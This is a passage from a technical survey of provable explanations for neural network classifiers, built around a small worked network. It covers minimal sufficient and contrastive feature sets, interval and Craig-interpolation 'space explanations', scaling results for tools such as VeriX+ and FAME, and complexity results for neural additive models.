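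Problems of this "there exists, such that for all" form make up the class Σ2P, which contains the problems that would be in NP if any NP problem could be solved in a single step. Barceló and colleagues prove that finding the smallest sufficient set is among the hardest problems in the class. Refaeli and colleagues note that, under standard assumptions, this means no method can always find a smallest set with a polynomial number of verifier calls. For a 784-pixel image, delete-and-verify makes 784 calls, but there are 2⁷⁸⁴ candidate sets.

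Interactions are a large part of why this problem is hard. In a linear model, freeing a feature lowers the worst-case score by a fixed amount, so one can free features in order, starting with the smallest reduction, until the margin runs out. Barceló and colleagues confirm that the problem takes only polynomial time for linear models. *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (2026) uses the same idea for networks without interactions. In the small network, the reductions are not additive. Freeing x2 alone leaves the worst-case score at 5, and freeing x3 alone lowers it by 3, but freeing both lowers it by 15.

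### Contrastive sets

A set of features is contrastive if changing them together can flip the class while all other features keep their observed values. In the example, no single feature is contrastive, because the other two always fix the class when held at their observed values. Every pair is contrastive. Changing x1 and x3 flips the class at (0, 1, 0), changing x1 and x2 flips it at (0, 4, 3), and changing x2 and x3 flips it at (1, 4, 0).

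Contrastive and sufficient sets determine each other. A set S is sufficient exactly when it shares at least one feature with every contrastive set. If S shares no feature with some contrastive set, all the features in that set are free to change and can flip the class. Conversely, if S is not sufficient, some counterexample changes only features outside S, and those features form a contrastive set that shares none with S. A set that shares at least one element with every set in a collection is called a hitting set. The subset-minimal sufficient sets are thus the minimal hitting sets of the contrastive sets, and *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022) explains that the subset-minimal contrastive sets are likewise the minimal hitting sets of the sufficient sets. In the example, any two features form a minimal hitting set of the three pairs.

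To find the smallest sufficient set using this relation, an algorithm collects some contrastive sets, computes the smallest set that hits them all, and uses the verifier to check whether that set is sufficient. If it is, no smaller sufficient set exists. If not, the counterexample supplies a new contrastive set and the search continues. Computing a smallest hitting set is NP-hard, but *Formally Explaining Neural Networks within Reactive Systems* (2023) notes that modern solvers can do it in practice, and that this method is often faster than a direct search. The search can still take very long in the worst case, since the number of contrastive sets can be enormous. Wu, Wu and Barrett judged such methods too computationally demanding for large image models and computed subset-minimal sets instead.

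*On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations* (2020) shows that computing a contrastive set takes fewer solver calls than computing a sufficient set. Small contrastive sets also speed up delete-and-verify. Kolárik and colleagues explain that once the algorithm frees one member of a contrastive pair, it must keep the other and can skip the query for it.

### What a pair proves about joint influence

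Suppose two features form a contrastive pair and neither can flip the class alone. If the original class is coded as 1 and any other as 0, moving both features to their values in the counterexample gives 0, while moving only one or neither gives 1. The mixed difference is 0 − 1 − 1 + 1 = −1, so the two features provably interact in the predicted class. The same argument works for larger groups. If a subset-minimal contrastive set has five features, every partial change leaves the class unchanged and the full change flips it, so all five interact as a group. Few other methods can prove an interaction of that order with a single counterexample and a proof of minimality.

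However, this does not prove that the features interact in the score. Consider G = x1 + x2 + x3 − 1.5, with each feature between 0 and 1, at the input (1, 1, 1). Fixing any two features at 1 keeps G at 0.5 or more, and setting any two to 0 brings it down to −0.5. G has the same sufficient and contrastive sets as the small network, but it is a plain sum, so the interaction comes entirely from the threshold at zero. To check whether features also interact in the score, one can compute its mixed difference between the observed input and the counterexample. This difference is zero for G, but for x1 and x3 in the small network it is the −4 that already appeared in the Archipelago score, so those two features interact in the score too.

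A sufficient pair proves even less about interaction than a contrastive one. For example, suppose a network with features that are 0 or 1 outputs x1 when x3 = 0 and x2 when x3 = 1. At (1, 1, 0), x1 and x2 form a subset-minimal sufficient set, since fixing both at 1 makes the output 1 for either value of x3. But the output equals x1·(1 − x3) + x2·x3, and no term contains both x1 and x2. Each interacts with x3, which is missing from the explanation, but they do not interact with each other. The members of a sufficient set therefore need not interact with one another.

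Neither kind of set gives the form, strength or direction of the joint effect. The pair {x1, x3} would be contrastive whether the score fell to −4 or to −0.001. The set also doesn't show that lowering the two features can flip the prediction while raising them can't. A counterexample gives one change that flips the prediction, but not the point at which it starts to flip.

### Intervals

An interval explanation gives some of that missing information by replacing exact values with ranges. For the small network, Kolárik and colleagues give the example 1 ≤ x1 ≤ 4 and 3 ≤ x3 ≤ 4, with x2 free. These ranges cover a box of inputs, whereas fixing x1 = 1 and x3 = 3 covers only a line. A common method starts from a subset-minimal sufficient set and widens one feature's range at a time, as long as the verifier can prove that the class holds. *Delivering Inflated Explanations* (2023) shows that these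 widened explanations keep the hitting-set relation with contrastive sets.

The order in which the ranges are widened matters here too. With x2 free, the class is certain to be 1 exactly when 6x1 + 5x3 ≥ 16. Widening x1 first extends its range down to 1/6 and leaves x3 between 3 and 4. Widening x3 first extends its range down to 2 and leaves x1 between 1 and 4. The second box is the largest that contains the observed input, but its area is only 6, compared with about 11.7 for the whole region where the class is certain.

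No box can do better, because a box limits each feature separately. A low x1 is safe if x3 is high enough, and a low x3 is safe if x1 is high enough. A box that allowed both low values would also allow them together, which is not safe. Expressing this trade-off requires a formula that contains both features, such as x1 + x3 ≥ 4.

### How far the methods scale

Sampling-based methods are much faster than provable ones, but their sets are rarely sufficient. In *Explaining, Fast and Slow*, Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2025) checked the sets from two such methods, Anchors and SIS, on benchmarks of handwritten digits (MNIST), small photographs (CIFAR-10) and traffic signs (GTSRB). Anchors took about a second or less per image, and its sets were sufficient for 25% of the images in MNIST, 3% in CIFAR-10 and 17% in GTSRB. The sets from SIS were sufficient for 22%, 0% and 6%.

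Their own method speeds up the proofs by abstraction and refinement. It merges neurons that behave alike into a smaller network, whose output intervals contain every output of the original. A set of features that is sufficient for the small network is therefore provably sufficient for the original. If the check fails, the method runs the counterexample through the original network. If the class changes there too, the feature stays in the explanation. Otherwise the merging was too coarse, so the method splits some of the merged neurons and repeats the check. The average time per image fell from 208 to 122 seconds on MNIST, from 1,838 to 1,181 on CIFAR-10 and from 23,504 to 10,235 on GTSRB, which is still almost three hours. The gain is larger for users who stop early. After 100 seconds on MNIST, the provably sufficient sets had 204 pixels on average, compared with 409 for plain delete-and-verify.

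FAME (Boumazouza et al., 2026) can soundly free many features at once. It uses linear bound propagation to compute an upper bound on how far each rival class can get ahead of the predicted one. This bound is a constant plus one term per free feature. If a batch of features keeps the bound at or below zero for every rival class, FAME can free the whole batch, because the bound already accounts for all the features changing together. The bounds are very loose at first, so FAME considers only inputs in which at most m further features change, frees what it can, and recomputes the bounds. VeriX+ can then shrink the result to a subset-minimal set. The table compares this combination with VeriX+ alone on a laptop-class processor.

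| Network | VeriX+ alone | FAME, then VeriX+ |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 280 features, 14 s | 224 features, 14 s |
| MNIST, convolutional | 160 features, 57 s | 114 features, 34 s |
| GTSRB, fully connected | 313 features, 56 s | 333 features, 9 s |
| GTSRB, convolutional | 338 features, 185 s | 322 features, 138 s |

On the third network, the faster method gave larger explanations, which can happen when the aim is a subset-minimal set rather than a smallest one. These networks are also tiny; the first has two hidden layers of ten units each. Boumazouza and colleagues also tested FAME on ResNet-2B, a small residual network for CIFAR-10 on which exact methods ran out of time or memory. A single round of FAME removed only about 5 of the 1,024 pixels from the explanation. Repeated rounds removed 476 in about 32 minutes per image on a data-centre graphics processor, although the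 average they report for the full pipeline is only 241. More than half of the image remained in the explanation in both cases, and the pixel changes were limited to 2/255 of the brightness range. The remaining pixels are sufficient to fix the prediction, but FAME can prove only that its own bounds don't allow any other single pixel to be removed.

Domain slicing targets the harder case in which free features range over the whole domain. Queiroz and colleagues split the range of a feature, for example in half, and simplify the network separately on each slice, where more of its ReLUs are always on or always off. A set of features is sufficient only if it guarantees the prediction on every slice. With up to three slices, explanation times fell by about 40% for some deeper networks, but for small ones the overhead often exceeded the time saved. The queries also differ only in which features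 they fix, so results from one can speed up another. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) reuses impossible combinations of ReLU states found in earlier queries, since a combination that is impossible on one region is also impossible on any smaller region inside it.

*Towards Verified and Targeted Explanations through Formal Methods* (Wang, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues, 2026) offers a narrower guarantee, which covers only one class that the user names as dangerous. For example, mistaking a stop sign for a 60 km/h sign is worse than mistaking it for a no-passing sign, so the user might name the 60 km/h class. The tool, ViTaX, ranks the features by how strongly they push the network towards the named class, then searches for the longest stretch from the top of the ranking that can vary by ε without that class overtaking the predicted one. The number of verifier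 calls grows logarithmically with the number of features. But the features in this explanation vary while all others stay fixed, which is the opposite of a sufficient set. The proof rules out a joint effect of these features large enough to reach the named class, but it doesn't cover the other classes.

For images, a set of 300 pixels is also impossible for people to interpret as a reason. *Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks* (Soria, Chihani and colleagues, 2025) applies sufficiency to networks that compare parts of an image with learned prototypes, such as the beak of a royal penguin. The usual explanation for a decision by these networks lists the best-matching prototypes. In a worked example, "royal beak" scores 8 and the network predicts a royal penguin. A second image has the same beak score, but its emperor-penguin features score 6 and 7 and the network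 predicts an emperor penguin, so the beak score alone was not a sufficient reason for the first prediction. The method adds conditions on the similarity scores until they guarantee the class, using geometric bounds on the distances to the prototypes without calling a verifier.

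## Formulas that relate several features, computed by Craig interpolation

In the small network, the condition x1 + x3 ≥ 4 guarantees class 1 for any value of x2. Since x2 is at most 4, it cannot exceed x1 + x3, so h2 stays off and the score is 2x1 + x3, which is never negative. In the square spanned by x1 and x3, this condition covers an area of 8, while the largest box around the observed values covers 6.

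Labbaf, Kolárik and colleagues (2025), in *Space Explanations of Neural Network Classification*, call a formula of this kind a space explanation. The only requirement is that every input in the domain that satisfies the formula receives the same class. Sufficient sets and intervals meet this requirement too, but a space explanation can have any shape. Their tool, SpEXplAIn, computes them by Craig interpolation, a technique from mathematical logic. Verification researchers adopted the technique when they found that it could supply loop invariants, facts that stay true however often a program repeats a loop (Rümmer, 2026, *Craig Interpolation in Program Verification*).

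### From a contradiction to an explanation

For the sample (1, 1, 3), which the network assigns to class 1, the method works as follows:

1. Write the network and the domain as a formula. For the small network, this consists of the equations for h1, h2 and F, with two cases for each ReLU, and the limits 0 and 4 for each feature.
2. Add "not this class", which is F < 0. The formula still has solutions, because some inputs belong to class 2.
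3. Add the sample: x1 = 1, x2 = 1 and x3 = 3. Now there are no solutions.
4. Have a solver prove that there are none, and extract an interpolant from the proof.

A Craig interpolant of A (the sample) and B (the formula from the first two steps) is a formula that follows from A, contradicts B, and contains only variables that occur in both. The sample satisfies the interpolant because the interpolant follows from A, and no input that satisfies it can belong to another class because it contradicts B. The interpolant is therefore a space explanation. It contains no variables for hidden units, since those occur only in B.

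This takes a single solver query, whereas delete-and-verify needs one per feature. The query is also fairly easy because the sample fixes every input, so the proof can follow the network's computation forwards.

### How adding inequalities produces a relation

The interpolants contain several features because of Farkas' lemma. By this lemma, if a set of linear inequalities has no solution, one can multiply them by non-negative numbers and add them up to get a contradiction such as 0 ≥ 2. Rümmer shows that the part of this sum that comes from A is an interpolant. It follows from A, and it contradicts B because adding the part from B produces the contradiction. A variable that occurs only in A must cancel out within A's part, because nothing in B could cancel it.

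In the small network, the input of h1 is never negative, so only h2 needs two cases. If h2 is off, F equals 2x1 + x3, and F < 0 contradicts the domain without any help from the sample. If h2 is on, then x2 − x1 − x3 > 0. The sample supplies x1 ≥ 1 and x3 ≥ 3, and the domain supplies x2 ≤ 4. Now add everything up:

(x1 − 1) + (x3 − 3) + (4 − x2) + (x2 − x1 − x3) = 0.

The first three brackets are at least zero and the last is positive, so their sum should be positive, but it is 0, a contradiction. The brackets that come from the sample give (x1 − 1) + (x3 − 3) ≥ 0, or x1 + x3 ≥ 4. The cases here come from B, so the interpolant is the conjunction of the interpolants for each case. The first case adds no condition, so the whole explanation is x1 + x3 ≥ 4.

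A different proof gives a different formula. If the solver uses the sample's own x2 ≤ 1 instead of the domain's x2 ≤ 4, the sample's share becomes x1 − x2 + x3 ≥ 3. When h2 is on, the score is F = 6x1 − 4x2 + 5x3, so if the solver also uses F < 0, the sample's share becomes 6x1 − 4x2 + 5x3 ≥ 17.

*A Survey of Satisfiability Modulo Theory* (2016) describes the interpolant geometrically, as a plane that separates two polyhedra. In the example, one polyhedron is the sample point and the other is a set of inputs that B allows. Adding up the sample's inequalities puts the plane through the sample. The dual method adds up B's inequalities and negates the result, which moves the plane as far from the sample as that proof allows. SpEXplAIn calls these two settings "strong" and "weak", because a formula that more inputs satisfy is logically weaker. The table gives both formulas for each of the three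 proofs, with the share of the domain that each formula covers.

| Facts from B that the proof uses | Strong | Weak |
|---|---|---|
| h2 is on, x2 ≤ 4 | x1 + x3 ≥ 4 (50%) | x1 + x3 ≥ 4 (50%) |
| h2 is on | x1 − x2 + x3 ≥ 3 (32%) | x1 − x2 + x3 ≥ 0 (83%) |
| h2 is on, F < 0 | 6x1 − 4x2 + 5x3 ≥ 17 (39%) | 6x1 − 4x2 + 5x3 ≥ 0 (91%) |

The last formula describes the exact region of class 1, which we can also write as 6x1 + 5x3 ≥ 4x2. When h2 is on, this inequality is equivalent to F ≥ 0. When h2 is off, x2 is at most x1 + x3, so the inequality holds, and the class is also 1.

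SpEXplAIn has three more settings. "Mid" places the plane halfway between strong and weak, which gives 6x1 − 4x2 + 5x3 ≥ 8.5 in the last row. "Stronger" keeps the sample's inequalities separate where possible. *Efficient Generation of Craig Interpolants in Satisfiability Modulo Theories* (2009) points out that inequalities are summed only to eliminate variables that B does not contain. A sample has no such variables, so "stronger" returns the bounds x1 ≥ 1, x2 ≤ 1 and x3 ≥ 3, which cover 5% of the domain and do not relate the features to one another. "Weaker" is the dual of "stronger". It can join inequalities with "or", so the region it describes need not be convex.

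Separate inequalities are useful in program verification, and *Using linear algebra in decomposition of Farkas interpolants* (Blicha, Hyvärinen and colleagues, 2021) presents a method for splitting a summed inequality into separate ones. In the paper's example, a verifier that receives x + y ≥ 0 goes on to x + 2y ≥ 0, then x + 3y ≥ 0, and never finishes, but one that receives x ≥ 0 and y ≥ 0 completes the proof at once. For explanations, the summed inequality is more useful because it contains the trade-off between the features.

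### Generalize, Reduce and Capture

Labbaf and colleagues build their explanations from three operations. One of them, Generalize, performs the interpolation and can start from a sample or an existing explanation.

Reduce removes conditions that the proof does not need. For the sample (1, 1, 3), it can drop x2 = 1 and leave x1 = 1 and x3 = 3, which is a sufficient set. The tool's manual, USI's *install spexplain*, describes an option that first splits each equation into two inequalities. Reduce can then also drop x1 ≤ 1 and x3 ≤ 3, leaving x1 ≥ 1 and x3 ≥ 3. The fast version has no guarantee on the size of the result, while the exhaustive version continues until it can't drop any more conditions.

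Capture interpolates only the features the user selects and holds the others at the sample's values. With x2 held at 1, the weak setting can return 6x1 + 5x3 ≥ 4. This is the exact boundary for x2 = 1, but at x2 = 4, class 1 requires 6x1 + 5x3 ≥ 16. A formula from Capture is therefore valid only with the other features fixed at the sample's values.

### The heart attack, obesity and digit experiments

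Labbaf and colleagues tested the method on three networks. The first uses 13 features to predict whether a patient's risk of a heart attack is high or low, and has one hidden layer of 50 units. The second uses 15 features to assign people to one of seven obesity levels, and has hidden layers of 10, 20 and 10 units. The third classifies the 784-pixel handwritten digits of MNIST with one layer of 200 units. They explained the first network's predictions for 303 patients and 50 predictions from each of the other two. The table shows the average share of features that each setting relaxed, meaning the formula no longer fixed them to a single value, and the average number of terms (equations and inequalities).

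| Setting | Heart attack | Obesity | MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger | 0%, 20 terms | 0%, 29 terms | 0%, 927 terms |
| Strong | 97%, 51 terms | 72%, 46 terms | 100%, 209 terms |
| Mid | 100%, 51 terms | 100%, 46 terms | 100%, 209 terms |
| Weak | 100%, 51 terms | 100%, 46 terms | 100%, 209 terms |
| Weaker | 100%, 198 terms | 100%, 64 terms | 100%, 67,331 terms |
| Time per explanation | 0.03–0.04 s | 0.30–0.42 s | 9–11 s |

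In the three middle rows, the number of terms equals the number of hidden units plus the number of rival classes (50 + 1, 40 + 6 and 200 + 9), a pattern that Labbaf and colleagues do not comment on. This suggests that the formula contains one inequality for each hidden unit, which keeps the unit on or off as it is at the sample, and one for each rival class. One of their small examples fits the pattern, since it contains the conditions 2x1 + x3 ≥ 7 and x1 − x2 + x3 ≥ 2, whose left-hand sides are the input of h1 and the negated input of h2.

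On the heart attack network, they also compared Generalize, at the weak setting, with older kinds of explanation. Sufficient sets took 13 solver calls and 0.08 seconds on average and freed 38% of the features. Widening them into intervals took about 40 calls and 0.53 seconds and relaxed 79%. Generalize relaxed all the features with one call in 0.04 seconds. The percentages are not directly comparable, because a feature outside a sufficient set can take any value, whereas a relaxed feature may be able to move only slightly. Direct comparisons of the regions were inconclusive, since the interpolants and the intervals usually overlapped without either containing the other. The older explanations were also much shorter, with eight or nine terms instead of 51.

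Shortening the formulas took far longer than computing them. The exhaustive version of Reduce cut the strong formulas for the heart attack network from 51 terms to 3.8 on average, but raised the time from 0.04 to 17 seconds. On the other two networks, it exceeded the limit of two hours per dataset. On MNIST, even the fast version finished only for the "stronger" formulas, which it did not shorten.

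In the best-known example, which relates age and cholesterol, Labbaf and colleagues used Capture to hold a patient's 11 other values fixed and obtained a polygon that closely follows the sloping boundary between high and low risk. For that patient, the age at which the network's prediction changes therefore depends on cholesterol. Capture also simplified better than Generalize. After exhaustive reduction, Capture's region in the plane of age and cholesterol was larger than Generalize's for 65% of the patients, and for the other 35% neither region contained the other. In a similar plot of age and blood pressure, the network predicts high risk at older ages and lower blood pressures. Labbaf and colleagues say that some of these relations resemble real-world phenomena, although doctors usually regard high blood pressure as the risk factor.

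### Deeper networks

Labbaf and colleagues compared how their method and VeriX, which computes sufficient sets, scale on MNIST. When they enlarged the images from 10 × 10 to 50 × 50 pixels, VeriX's running time rose steeply while Generalize's hardly changed. When they increased the number of hidden layers from one to four, Generalize slowed down more than VeriX. Its general-purpose solver is not specialized for neural networks and may try many combinations of ReLU cases that are irrelevant to the sample.

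*Neuron Activation-based Computation of Logical Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* (Kolárik, Labbaf et al., September 2026) gives the solver this missing information by running the network on the sample, which shows which units are on and which are off. "Guide-all" makes the solver try those cases first. This affects only the order of the search, so the encoding still describes the whole network. "Fix-all" deletes the other cases, which leaves a simpler network without ReLU choices. An explanation of the simpler network might be wrong for the original, so the method adds the condition that every hidden unit stays in the state it has on the sample. The two networks are identical wherever that condition holds, so the combined formula is a valid explanation of the original.

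For the small network at (1, 1, 3), Fix-all replaces h1 by 2x1 + x3 and h2 by 0. The simplified score is 2x1 + x3, which is never negative, so the explanation needs only the added conditions:

2x1 + x3 > 0 and x1 − x2 + x3 ≥ 0.

These cover 83% of the domain, whereas the strong interpolant x1 − x2 + x3 ≥ 3 covers 32%. They differ because the added conditions run along the boundary where a unit switches, while the strong interpolant runs through the sample. This helps explain a result that Kolárik and colleagues call counter-intuitive. On heart attack networks with one to four hidden layers, every Guide-all explanation lay inside the corresponding Fix-all explanation, although Fix-all restricts the network.

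A third version, Hybrid, fixes fewer units. It searches for a slightly altered input that the network assigns to another class, then fixes only the units that are the same for both inputs.

Kolárik and colleagues tested these versions on networks with 50 units per layer, with up to 14 hidden layers for images and up to 8 for medical data. They explained 100 inputs per dataset, with time limits of 5 to 15 minutes each. The original method never finished on heart attack networks with more than four layers. Fix-all was the fastest on the medical data and on traffic signs, but had timeouts on deeper networks for MNIST and the small photographs of CIFAR-10. Hybrid avoided these timeouts and was usually the best or second best. VeriX was much slower on images, but slightly faster than all the new versions on the heart attack data. With 200 units per layer, more of the methods timed out, and VeriX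 failed on most of the image tasks. The comparison leaves out the strongest competitor, the newer VeriX+, because they could not get it to run on most of their tests.

The new method's formulas can also take up tens or hundreds of megabytes, compared with a few kilobytes for an explanation from VeriX. So far the experiments cover only fully connected ReLU networks, though the theory extends to convolutional ones. Like most verifiers, the method assumes exact arithmetic, and Kolárik and colleagues note that interpolation with floating-point numbers is much harder.

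### Making long formulas readable

A formula with hundreds of inequalities is hard to read, so the Lugano group plots it two features at a time. A slice varies two features and fixes all the others, as in the plot of age and cholesterol. A projection shows every pair of values that satisfies the formula for at least one setting of the other features. Projections can be misleading, because a pair inside the coloured area may satisfy the formula only for some patients. In the examples that Labbaf and colleagues plotted, the "weaker" formulas filled the whole projection without covering the whole domain.

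Leopardi, Labbaf and colleagues, in *Interpreting Logical Explanations of Classifying Neural Networks*, extract simpler geometric objects. One is the longest line segment inside the region, which they estimate by drawing random pairs of points on its surface and keeping the pair that is furthest apart. For age (X1) and cholesterol (X5), both scaled to lie between 0 and 1, they obtain

0.3 ≤ X1 ≤ 1 and X5 = −0.096·X1 + 0.24.

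If the region is convex, it contains the whole segment, so the class is certain to stay the same along it. Leopardi and colleagues read the equation as a linear relation between the two features, but a box that limits each feature separately can produce the same equation, because its longest segment is its diagonal. A box with age between 0.3 and 1 and cholesterol between 0.144 and 0.211 would produce exactly this one. The slope of the segment is therefore not evidence of a trade-off. The inequalities that form the region's sloping edges are better evidence.

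For images, Leopardi and colleagues compute the point in the region closest to a completely black image, which shows how far the pixels can darken together while the formula still guarantees the digit. They also estimate a region's volume by drawing random points and counting how many satisfy the formula. On the heart attack network, which is 85% accurate, weak explanations covered on average 0.35% of the domain and strong ones 0.0008%. These percentages look small because there are 13 features, and a box with 0.35% of the volume could still span about 65% of each feature's range.

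### A joint condition is not yet an interaction

Labbaf and colleagues write that space explanations capture relationships among features, and repeated this in July 2026 in *Using Craig Interpolation for Explanation of Neural Networks (Abstract)*. The claim is true in the sense that the formulas contain conditions on several features at once. None of the Lugano papers addresses whether these features also interact in the score, so the argument below relies on the definition of an interaction and on the small network.

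The score of the small network is non-additive, with a mixed difference of −16 for x1 and x3 when x2 is 4. Its exact region for class 1 is 6x1 − 4x2 + 5x3 ≥ 0. A second network with the score 6x1 − 4x2 + 5x3 would assign every input the same class as the first, but its score is additive. Every formula that explains one network also explains the other, so even an exact space explanation cannot show that only the first has an interaction in its score. The condition x1 + x3 ≥ 4 does not show an interaction either, because the additive score x1 + x3 − 4 also produces it. The same is true of some curved boundaries. For example, (x1 − 2)² + (x3 − 2)² ≥ 1 describes everything outside a circle, and its left-hand side is additive.

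A feature can appear in a valid formula without affecting the network's output. If the score is x1 − 1, then x1 − x3 ≥ 1 guarantees class 1, because x3 is never negative. A space explanation is a sufficient condition, so the class may be the same on the other side of its boundary. To show that both features matter, one also needs inputs beyond the boundary that the network assigns to a different class.

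Many of these formulas describe regions in which the features do not interact. In a region where no hidden unit switches on or off, a ReLU network computes a single linear function, so every mixed difference is zero. Fix-all explanations cover only such regions, unless the user leaves some units free because their input at the sample is close to zero. The same must hold for most strong explanations from the original method on the heart attack networks, because 98% of them were equivalent to Guide-all explanations, which lay inside the Fix-all ones. In the small network, the formula x1 − x2 + x3 ≥ 0 contains all three features, but it describes the region where h2 is off and the score is the linear function 2x1 + x3.

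The interaction appears when x1 and x3 cross that boundary and h2 switches on, so an inequality of this type is a good hint about where to look for interactions. The next step is to look for a nonzero mixed difference among four points on both sides of the boundary.

For some class patterns, the formulas alone are enough. Take four inputs that differ only in two features, with values a or a′ for the first and b or b′ for the second. Suppose one formula guarantees class 1 at (a, b) and (a′, b′), and another guarantees class 2 at (a, b′) and (a′, b). The score is then at least zero at the first two points and negative at the other two, so

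F(a′, b′) − F(a′, b) − F(a, b′) + F(a, b) > 0.

This pattern proves that the two features interact in the score, without requiring any score values to be computed. "Exclusive or" is an example. The small network doesn't have this pattern anywhere, because an additive score can reproduce all its classes, so its interaction can be found only by examining the score itself.

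## Networks built from small components with known interactions

Interactions are hard to find in a trained network, but a designer can build a network in which only certain interactions are possible. The simplest design allows none. Agarwal, Melnick and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Additive Models*, give each feature its own small network and add up the outputs:

F(x) = b + Σ f_i(x_i), with i running over all features.

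Here b is a constant. Every mixed difference of this score is zero, however the model is trained. Each f_i can be plotted as a curve, and Agarwal and colleagues point out that these plots describe exactly how the model computes its predictions.

The any-order version also allows components with several features:

F(x) = b + Σ f_T(x_T), with T running over a chosen list of feature groups.

The order of the model is the size of its largest group. Features can interact in the score only if some group contains them all. Otherwise the score is a sum of terms that each leave out at least one of the features, which by definition means they do not interact. This holds for every input and needs no verifier. However, a group can also contain features that do not interact. The small network from the earlier sections, F = h1 − 4·h2, has one component for {x1, x3} and one for {x1, x2, x3}, but the first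 equals 2x1 + x3 on the domain, so x1 and x3 do not interact within it.

### The smallest sufficient set without interactions

Suppose the score F(x) is positive. Freeing feature i can lower it by at most f_i(x_i) minus the minimum of f_i over the allowed range. Without interactions these drops add up, so the smallest set of fixed features can be found as for a linear model, by freeing the features with the smallest drops first, as long as the total drop does not exceed F(x).

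Finding the minimum of f_i requires a verifier because f_i is a neural network. The algorithm in *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* sets lower and upper bounds on each drop and halves the interval between them with each query, until the intervals no longer overlap and the order of the drops is certain. Each query takes little compute because it concerns a network with a single input. A binary search along the ordered list then finds the point where the combined drops use up the margin. Even if some drops are nearly tied, the total number of queries is at most linear in the size of the model, whereas for general networks it can be exponential.

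On a breast cancer dataset, the sets averaged 4.0 features and took 36 seconds to compute, compared with 16.6 features and 635 seconds for delete-and-verify in a fixed order. On HELOC, a dataset about home-equity loans, the sets were also smaller (5.6 features compared with 15.6) but took longer to compute (318 seconds compared with 146).

Plotting the curves cannot replace the verifier, because a plot samples each curve and can miss a narrow dip. When the experimenters replaced each query with 1,000 evenly spaced samples, the verifier could confirm only 31% of the resulting sets on credit-fraud data and 25% on HELOC.

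*Additive Models Explained* (Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz, 2025) shows that the difficulty of finding the smallest set depends on the type of input. If each feature has only a few possible values, a program can try them all and find the set in polynomial time. With continuous features, the problem is coNP-hard for neural additive models.

### Small groups make the problem hard again

According to a theorem by Refaeli and colleagues, finding the smallest sufficient set is Σ2P-hard for additive networks whose groups have at most k features, for some constant k, as it is for unrestricted networks. This is true even if every feature is 0 or 1. With such features, the problem is easy when there are no interactions, so the interactions alone make it hard.

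The published proof has a gap. It starts from a logic puzzle in which every term has at most d variables and one term contains all the variables. Such a puzzle has at most d variables in total, which makes it easy. But the theorem is true, and a different construction proves it. Take a list of conditions such as "u1 and not u2 and y1", each with at most three variables. Can one choose the u's so that at least one condition holds whatever the y's are? This is a standard Σ2P-complete problem, and an additive network can encode it:

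- Each u_i becomes two features, a_i for "u_i is true" and b_i for "u_i is false". Each y is also a feature.
- Each condition becomes a component that outputs 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise, with a_i standing for "u_i" and b_i for "not u_i".
- For each i, another component subtracts a very large number if a_i and b_i are both 0.
- The constant b is −½, so the score is positive exactly when some condition holds and nothing is subtracted.

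At the observed input, every a_i and b_i is 1, and the y's have values that make some condition hold. A sufficient set must contain a_i or b_i for each i, because otherwise both could change to 0. If the set can have no more features than there are u's, it contains exactly one of each pair and none of the y's. Choosing the set is then the same as choosing values for the u's, and the set is sufficient exactly when those values work for all values of the y's.

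No component here has more than three features, and even pairs are enough. For p, q and r equal to 0 or 1, the product pqr is the smaller of the two values that

pq + pr + qr + w·(1 − p − q − r)

takes at w = 0 and w = 1. An extra feature w can therefore replace a three-way component with pairs, without changing the worst-case score. So there is little hope of an efficient method for all additive networks with pairs. Refaeli and colleagues offer two ways around this: a stricter definition of sufficiency, and a restriction on how the groups overlap.

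### Giving each component its own copy of a shared feature

Their example of the stricter definition has three features, each 0 or 1, and two components, f12 and f23, which share x2. The constant is zero and the observed input is (1, 0, 1). The table shows what happens if x1 and x3 stay at 1 while x2 varies.

| | f12 | f23 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| x2 = 0 | −2 | 3 | 1 |
| x2 = 1 | 3 | −2 | 1 |

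The score is 1 either way, so {x1, x3} is sufficient. Strong sufficiency requires the class to stay the same even if each component has its own copy of x2, with its own value. With x2 = 0 in f12 and x2 = 1 in f23, the sum is −4, so {x1, x3} is not strongly sufficient. Every strongly sufficient set is also sufficient in the ordinary sense, because the copies can all have the same value.

Interval bound propagation gives pessimistic bounds for the same reason. The copies make no difference if all components reach their minimum at the same value of the shared feature, as in the small network, where h1 and −4·h2 are both lowest when x1 and x3 are lowest.

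With separate copies, the drops add up again. If the score is positive and the features in U are free, the drop of component T is

Δ_T(U) = f_T(x_T) − min f_T(z_T),

where z_T ranges over the allowed inputs that keep the component's other features at their observed values. (For a negative score, the signs are reversed.) A set S is strongly sufficient exactly when

Σ Δ_T(T without S) ≤ |F(x)|, with the sum running over all components.

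In the example, f12 is already at its lower value, so its drop is 0. The drop of f23 is 5, so the total drop is 5, which exceeds the score of 1.

Sorting the features is no longer enough, because a component's drop depends on which combination of its features is free. Instead, an integer program, an optimization problem with whole-number variables, minimizes the size of the set subject to the sum condition. It has one 0-or-1 variable for each feature and one for each combination of free features in each component, so a pair has 4 combinations and a group of four has 16.

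The verifier supplies lower and upper limits for each drop. Solving the program with the lower limits gives a set no larger than the smallest strongly sufficient set, and solving it with the upper limits gives a set that is certain to be strongly sufficient. If the two sets have the same size, the second is a smallest strongly sufficient set. Otherwise, the algorithm halves the intervals between the limits and solves both programs again. Refaeli and colleagues prove that the number of rounds is at most linear in the size of the model. Each round still involves NP-hard problems, but solvers often handle problems of this kind well.

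### Merging groups that overlap

The other method keeps the ordinary definition of sufficiency and merges groups that share a feature until no two groups overlap. In the example, {x1, x2} and {x2, x3} become {x1, x2, x3}, and the new component is f12 + f23. Only one copy of x2 remains, and freeing it leaves the score at 1, so the algorithm identifies {x1, x3} as sufficient. After merging, strong and ordinary sufficiency are the same, and the two integer programs find a smallest set that is sufficient in the ordinary sense.

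The explanation is guaranteed to be the smallest only if each feature can vary independently, as in the experiments, where the limit ε applies to each feature separately. Refaeli and colleagues also state the theorem for other distances, such as Euclidean distance, where the features share a single limit on their combined change. The inputs to different components then cannot all change by the full amount at once, so the explanation is still sufficient but may not be the smallest.

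The method is practical only if the merged groups stay small, because a group of s features has 2^s combinations of free features. For example, if a network's 30 features interact only in the pairs (1, 2), (2, 3) and so on up to (29, 30), the pairs still merge into one group of 30, and grouping doesn't reduce the number of combinations.

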